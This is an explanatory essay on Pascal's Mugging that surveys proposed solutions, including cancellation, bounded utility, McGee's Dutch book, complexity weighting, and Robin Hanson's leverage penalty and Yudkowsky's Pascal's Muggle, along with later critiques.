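One reply was that a friend who suddenly claimed such powers would be far more likely to have a brain disease that made him lie than to have them. Another was that someone who really had them would surely have better uses for them than collecting small sums of money, so making the claim might even be evidence against it. Both replies make the mugger's story less credible, but the opposite possibilities cancel out only if a and b end up exactly equal, and neither reply gives a reason to expect that.

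### How exact the match would have to be

Yudkowsky returned to the argument in *Pascal's Muggle*, where he listed cancellation among the "silly things" people had said in reply to the mugger. He argued that opposite outcomes won't balance exactly in practice unless some mathematical requirement forces them to. Even if the two hypotheses had exactly equal priors, the mugger's words would also have to be exactly as probable under both. In the 2013 version, the mugger offers to save 3^^^3 people, and Yudkowsky says the match would have to hold to the log(3^^^3) decimal place.

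The first half of Vassar's argument is nearly right. A program in which the mugger kills people if you refuse can share almost all its code with one in which he kills them if you pay, so their probabilities should be within a modest factor of each other. But one extra bit in the shortest description of either scenario would halve its prior. If the mugger's scenario has a probability of 10 to the minus 4 million, the fraction with a Bible's worth of zeros, and its reverse has half that, the difference is half of 10 to the minus 4 million, which is still enormous when multiplied by 3^^^^3.

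The second half, that the mugger's words are equally probable either way, is no safer. Suppose the priors are exactly equal, and his words are one part in a trillion more probable if he means them than if he will do the reverse. The difference between the two probabilities is then about 10 to the minus 4,000,012, which adds only twelve zeros to the Bible's worth. The threat cancels only if his words are no evidence at all about which he will do, and Tarleton was right to find that implausible.

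Opposite possibilities can have exactly equal probabilities, as heads and tails do for a reasoner who knows that a coin is fair. But the Solomonoff prior has no rule that makes "kills if refused" and "kills if paid" equally probable. A programmer could add such a rule as another patch, but the AI would then have to treat the mugger's statement as irrelevant, whatever his record.

Yudkowsky and Tarleton therefore have the better argument about the agent in the post. But McCabe and Andrew were right that nobody has shown whether a or b is larger. Knowing only that they differ gives the agent no reason to hand over the five dollars the mugger wants rather than keep it.

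Duncan uses this kind of ignorance in his own case against Pascal. He argues that scripture favors the Christian god, that moral considerations favor the god who rewards skeptics, and that no human being can weigh these considerations finely enough to say which god is slightly more likely. He doesn't claim that the two are equally probable, but he thinks the responsible course is to make no judgment either way. This leaves the wager without a definite answer.

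A person could say the same about the mugger, and it would be a more honest reason for keeping the money than claiming that the possibilities cancel exactly. But it means not estimating the difference, and an agent that maximizes expected utility has to estimate it. Its prior assigns a probability to each hypothesis, and it has to act on whatever difference it finds. The same is true of typing QWERTYUIOP, so McCabe's example shows how serious the agent's problem is. The agent would have to work out the effects on 3^^^^3 strangers before typing anything.

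Yudkowsky concluded in 2013 that balancing the mugger's claim against its opposite could never be enough to keep the claim from dominating an agent's decisions. The agent has to assign a probability of about one in 3^^^3 or less to the mugger affecting 3^^^3 people at all, whether for good or ill.

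## Robin Hanson's reply and the proposals to limit utility

If opposite possibilities don't cancel, an agent that wants to keep its five dollars has to change either the value it puts on 3^^^^3 lives or the probability that it controls them. Several commenters on *Pascal's Mugging* tried changing the value first.

### Identical lives

Nick Tarleton passed on a suggestion from Michael Vassar that any number of identical lives should count as one. A human brain has only finitely many possible states, so there can't be 3^^^^3 different human beings, and nearly all of the mugger's victims would be copies. A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* later made a similar point, assuming roughly ten billion neurons per brain. If each neuron is either on or off, that allows 2^(10^10) brain states, a number with about three billion digits.

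This number is tiny compared with 3^^^^3, but still large enough for the mugging to work. Multiplying it by the fraction with a Bible's worth of zeros removes only about four million of its three billion digits. So the agent would still have to pay if the mugger threatened to kill one of every possible human being.

The suggestion also has the unpleasant consequence that torturing someone in an infinite universe does no harm, because an exact copy of the victim is almost certainly suffering somewhere already and copies add nothing. Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2006.

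Tarleton's alternative threat, of 3^^^^3 units of disutility by the agent's own measure, avoids the question of copies. Another commenter, Benquo, asked what a unit of disutility was and how there could be that many. The question was fair, because the mugger can carry out the threat only if some possible outcome is that bad according to the agent's utility function.

### A ceiling on utility

Neel Krishnaswami argued that every rational agent needs a bounded utility function, one with a fixed maximum and minimum. He first cited the St. Petersburg paradox, a gamble whose prize doubles with each coin toss until the coin lands tails, so that the expected prize is infinite. Yudkowsky replied that a casino has finite resources, so the agent can limit the game instead of its utilities. But that reply doesn't help against the mugger, who claims to come from a world that can run any finite computation,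 because the Solomonoff prior gives such a world a positive probability.

Krishnaswami then cited a result by the philosopher Vann McGee. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look favorable but together guarantee a loss. In *An airtight Dutch book* (1999), McGee constructs one against any agent that has an unbounded utility function and considers infinitely many outcomes possible. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives the following version, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The amounts are in units of utility.

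| | Tails on toss 1 | Tails on toss 2 | Tails on toss 3 | Tails on toss 4 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | |
| Bet 1 | +3 | | | | 1.5 |
| Bet 2 | −4 | +9 | | | 0.25 |
| Bet 3 | | −10 | +21 | | 0.125 |
| Bet 4 | | | −22 | +45 | 0.0625 |
| Bet 5 | | | | −46 | 0.03125 |
| All bets | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

Bet 5 also pays 93 if the first tails comes on toss 5, and the bets continue this way forever. (Bet 1 loses one unit if the coin never lands tails, which has probability zero.) Every bet has a positive expected gain, but an agent that accepts them all loses one unit whenever tails comes up. The stakes roughly double from bet to bet, so if utility is bounded, the prizes eventually become impossible.

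Yudkowsky answered in a separate post, *Trust in Bayes*. An agent that accepts any finite number of the bets comes out ahead on average, and only the complete infinite set guarantees a loss. He saw no reason why the right decision about the infinite set should be the limit of the right decisions about finite sets. He also argued that bounding utility doesn't prevent similar problems. If an agent's utility can't exceed 1, someone can offer it 0.5 today, then 0.75 if it waits a day, then 0.875 if it waits another, and it will wait forever and get nothing.

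Krishnaswami replied that Yudkowsky had misunderstood McGee. If the expected value of a series of bets can differ from the sum of their expected values, choosing each bet by its expected value no longer leads to the best result. He thought it "goofy" to call oneself a Bayesian and accept that.

Arntzenius and colleagues side with Yudkowsky on whether utility must be bounded. They would prefer to allow unbounded utilities because some unbounded preferences seem coherent. Their example is Methuselah, who would turn down a guaranteed dollar for any chance of extra life, however small, if it offered enough extra years. They also imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and that Eve will be expelled from the Garden if she takes infinitely many of them. Whatever else she takes, one more piece leaves her better off, but taking every piece is a disaster. They conclude that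 in infinite cases, rationality doesn't always require choosing an option that is better whatever else one chooses.

Methuselah's preferences may be coherent, so McGee's argument doesn't show that agents with unbounded utility are irrational. But Methuselah would pay a mugger who offered him enough extra years, which is a separate reason to dislike the way such agents behave.

Another argument for bounded utility comes from the foundations of decision theory. Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice allow only bounded utility functions. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem allows unbounded ones, but it covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes, and an agent with a Solomonoff prior always faces infinitely many.

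### What rescaling costs

Krishnaswami thought that we could give up unbounded utility without losing anything. If f is an unbounded utility function with no negative values, then f/(f + 1) ranks outcomes in the same order as f and never reaches 1.

This is true of outcomes that are certain, but not of gambles. Suppose f is the number of lives saved, and an agent can either save 100 people for certain or take a 99% chance of saving a million. An agent that maximizes expected f takes the gamble, which is worth 990,000 lives. An agent that maximizes the expected value of f/(f + 1) saves the 100 people, because the certain rescue is worth 100/101, or about 0.9901, and the gamble is worth just under 0.99.

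The rescaling stops the mugger for the same reason. The value of saving 3^^^^3 lives is just under 1, and multiplying that by a probability with a Bible's worth of zeros leaves practically nothing. A bound that works has to change some of the agent's choices between gambles. Yudkowsky objected in *Trust in Bayes* that such a bound implements "the wrong morality." He wrote that, at some point, a bounded agent would prefer a 50% chance of a decillion units of fun to a 49.99% chance of 3^^^3 units.

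A higher bound moves such choices further from ordinary life. In the discussion *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?*, one commenter objected that bounds are arbitrary and that the mugging still works if they are high enough. But they would have to be very high. With a bound worth a googol lives, any threat with a complexity well above 332 bits has a negligible expected loss, and the mugger's scenario surely needs more bits than that. An agent could care about every life in any civilization the known universe could plausibly hold and still refuse to pay the mugger five dollars.

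### Weighting people by complexity

Wei Dai, another commenter, proposed giving each person a weight that depends on how much information it takes to describe their universe and locate them in it. Under this proposal, the total weight of all the people a program simulates can't exceed the program's prior probability. Most of the mugger's 3^^^^3 victims would be extremely hard to locate among so many, so their individual weights would be tiny.

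Yudkowsky asked whether his own value was shrinking as the universe expanded and he became harder to locate. He also asked whether he could increase it by building a huge orbiting arrow that pointed at him, so that a very simple program could find him. Dai replied that expansion reduces everyone's weight by the same factor, which leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. He admitted the arrow was a more serious problem, but said it would raise the value of everyone nearby by almost as much.

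That reply doesn't help much, because an agent with these values could do a lot of good by its own standards by putting arrows over crowded cities instead of feeding the people in them. Dai was skeptical of the proposal himself and defended it mainly by arguing that expected utilities can't converge without some discount.

### Hanson's comment

Other commenters changed the probability. Clough trusted larger threats less, and Yudkowsky had replied to him with the physicists' calculation about the atmosphere. He added that the universe doesn't care what happens to us and that small events can have enormous effects, as the first self-replicating molecule did.

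Robin Hanson suggested assuming that states of the world in which many people are hurt have "low correlation with what any random person claims to be able to effect," rather than assuming that such states are improbable.

Yudkowsky at first misread Hanson's point as another arbitrary penalty on outcomes where many people get hurt. Then Vassar called it a great point and said that it was "fairly trivially provable," which made Yudkowsky look for a reason. He realized that if 3^^^^3 people exist, "they can't all have sole control over each other's existence."

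The proof relies on the fact that no two people can each have sole control over the same person's life, so the groups controlled by different people don't overlap. In a world of M people, at most M/N people can therefore have sole control over N or more others. A randomly chosen person has at most one chance in N of having that much control, however large the world is.

Suppose the mugger's scenario has a prior probability of 10 to the minus 4 million and you could be anyone in it. The probability that the scenario is real and that you are the person whose five dollars decides whether the others live is then about 10 to the minus 4 million divided by 3^^^^3. Multiplying by 3^^^^3 lives gives an expected loss of 10 to the minus 4 million lives. If the mugger names a bigger number, the probability falls by the same factor.

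Under Hanson's penalty, the physicists would still have needed to do their calculation. The world had over two billion people at the time, so a randomly chosen person had perhaps one chance in two billion of being able to decide everyone's fate. Thirty-one bits of evidence are enough to overcome those odds, and a physicist at Los Alamos had far more than that about where he worked.

### Pigs and powerless victims

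Yudkowsky asked for objections, and Vassar himself objected that the mugger could threaten to create a factory farm with 3^^^^^3 pigs. Yudkowsky replied that this had made his brain "asplode."

The problem with Hanson's argument is that it depends on who you might have been. Adding human victims makes it less likely that you are the person in control, because you might have been one of them, but adding pigs doesn't change that probability if a pig could never be in your position. The pigs' suffering still counts, so adding them raises the stakes without making the threat less probable. As a later commenter put it, the answer fails unless ethics and anthropics (reasoning about which observer you are likely to be) "use the same measure."

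Yudkowsky's 2013 version covers the case of pigs by counting points in a network of causes and effects rather than counting people. Few of these points can have unique control over 3^^^3 others, whether the others are people, pigs or moments in one very long life.

The mugger could also promise to tell his victims that they are powerless. You have received no such message, so you apparently can't be one of them. Yudkowsky had anticipated this objection and argued that in any general scenario where people have and use such power, the vast majority of minds are still subject to it, whatever they know.

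A commenter objected that Solomonoff induction doesn't work with general scenarios. It considers each program separately, and the program in which every victim knows he is powerless takes far fewer than 10^50 bits to describe. Its probability is therefore greater than 2^(-10^50), which is far too large to cancel 3^^^^3.

The commenter was right about the Solomonoff prior. A program that predicts what you will see has to specify your place in the world. It takes an enormous number of bits to single out a typical victim among 3^^^^3, but very few to specify "the person the mugger is talking to." The prior therefore assigns more probability to the one position with all the power, so Hanson's penalty has to be added separately. The commenter thought that anyone using the modified prior would also have to accept the Doomsday Argument. According to that argument, each of us is a random member of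 all the humans who will ever live, so humanity probably won't have a vast future.

### The Muggle under a split sky

Yudkowsky returned to Hanson's idea in *Pascal's Muggle*, where he called it a "leverage penalty." In the Harry Potter novels, a Muggle is a person without magic. Yudkowsky's Muggle refuses to pay a mugger who offers to save a googolplex lives, because he puts his own chance of affecting that many people at about one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears a hole in the sky. The Muggle accepts that the mugger may be a Matrix Lord, but still doesn't believe that the mugger will save a googolplex people.

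No possible experience could convince him, because he would need evidence on the order of a googol bits and his eyes send his brain only about a megabit per second. Yudkowsky puts the likelihood ratio from a century of such evidence at no more than 10^(10^26) to 1, a bound he regards as absurdly generous. That is still far less than a googolplex, which is 10^(10^100).

The same penalty would lead people to reject well-supported physics. Yudkowsky imagines that a colleague of the Muggle finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. The Muggle rejects the equations because, if they were true, people on Earth today would have too much influence.

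Yudkowsky shows that the penalty is harmless at smaller scales. If the hundred billion humans who have ever lived are responsible for 10^80 centuries of future life, the prior probability of being one of them is about 10^−68. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, which a person can get by looking around the room.

For the larger numbers, he offers a partial repair. The hole in the sky favors the mugger's claim by at least a billion to one, so the Muggle should raise his probability from 1/3^^^3 to a billion times that. Multiplying by 3^^^3 lives gives an expected gain of a billion lives, so the Muggle hands over the five dollars while remaining practically certain that the mugger is lying. His willingness to pay now depends on the strength of the evidence and no longer on the number of lives. Yudkowsky found this reasoning "a bit suspicious."

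Hanson's proposal also needs a complexity penalty. If an offer to save 3^^^3 lives has a probability of exactly 1/3^^^3 of being genuine, it saves one life on average, even with no evidence for it, and five dollars is a low price for a life. Yudkowsky's agent negotiates the price down to a penny. Worse, every possible number of lives adds another expected life to the total, so the sum is infinite. If the agent also halves the probability for each bit of complexity, the sum converges.

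But the second penalty invalidates the billion-life calculation. Evidence of a billion to one provides about 30 bits, too little to offset the complexity of a scenario that takes millions of bits to describe. The mugger would have to keep up the display for longer. If every bit counted as evidence, 13.3 million bits could reach the brain in about 13 seconds at a megabit per second.

To check that the two penalties are consistent, Yudkowsky describes a multiverse in which both would be correct. Each universe has an amount of reality that depends on the length of its program, and everything in the universe shares that amount. Dai's proposal is very similar, but it divides up people's moral worth instead of the probability of being them.

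Yudkowsky says that he would react differently to the hole in the sky. He would pay, admit that his prior had been wrong and listen carefully to the mugger. He concedes that this is logically inconsistent, but thinks it acceptable in a mind with limited computing power, as long as it sees the evidence and doesn't just imagine it. He calls the problem "wide-open." Hanson comments that Yudkowsky has understood his old suggestion, which Hanson hadn't thought much about at the time. He agrees that a leverage factor seems to solve the basic problem, but expects people to come up with new scenarios that would upset this solution.

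### Whether anyone believes the penalty

A critique posted on LessWrong in December 2017 argued that the leverage penalty isn't why people refuse to pay. Suppose the mugger tears open the sky and says that if his story is true, so is some unlikely proposition X. Most people would then think X more likely, and might bet on it at good odds. But someone who gave the mugger's story a probability near 1/3^^^3 would ignore what he said about X.

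The critic also rejected Yudkowsky's excuse for inconsistency. If you think there is one chance in a trillion of seeing the sky split, and would then give the mugger one chance in 1,000 of being honest, you already give his story a probability of at least 10^−15. Multiplying that by 3^^^3 brings back the original problem. Someone who has worked through the thought experiment can't blame the inconsistency on a lack of computing power. The objection is serious because Yudkowsky's sensible reaction to the hole in the sky depends on a probability that his penalty rules out.

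The critic also imagined 3^^^3 copies of you, one of whom meets a real Matrix Lord who will kill the rest if that copy refuses to pay. A policy of paying would then seem worth the cost, even without assuming that you are the copy he meets. A reader pointed out that some of the other copies would meet ordinary swindlers, and that the cost of paying them would also grow with the number of copies. The critic conceded the point.

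The critic concluded that people refuse because their utility functions are bounded. If there is some positive probability at which you would refuse to give up five dollars no matter how much good it might do, your utility function has an upper limit by definition. The critic took Yudkowsky's unease about the Muggle who pays as a sign that his utility function is bounded too.

The critic's other example involved no tiny probabilities. Humanity can either have a guaranteed future of 10^100 long and happy lives or take a gamble with a 10% chance of 10^102 such lives and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. If every life counts equally, the gamble is ten times better. The critic expected almost everyone to choose the guaranteed future, though one reader was inclined to take the gamble.
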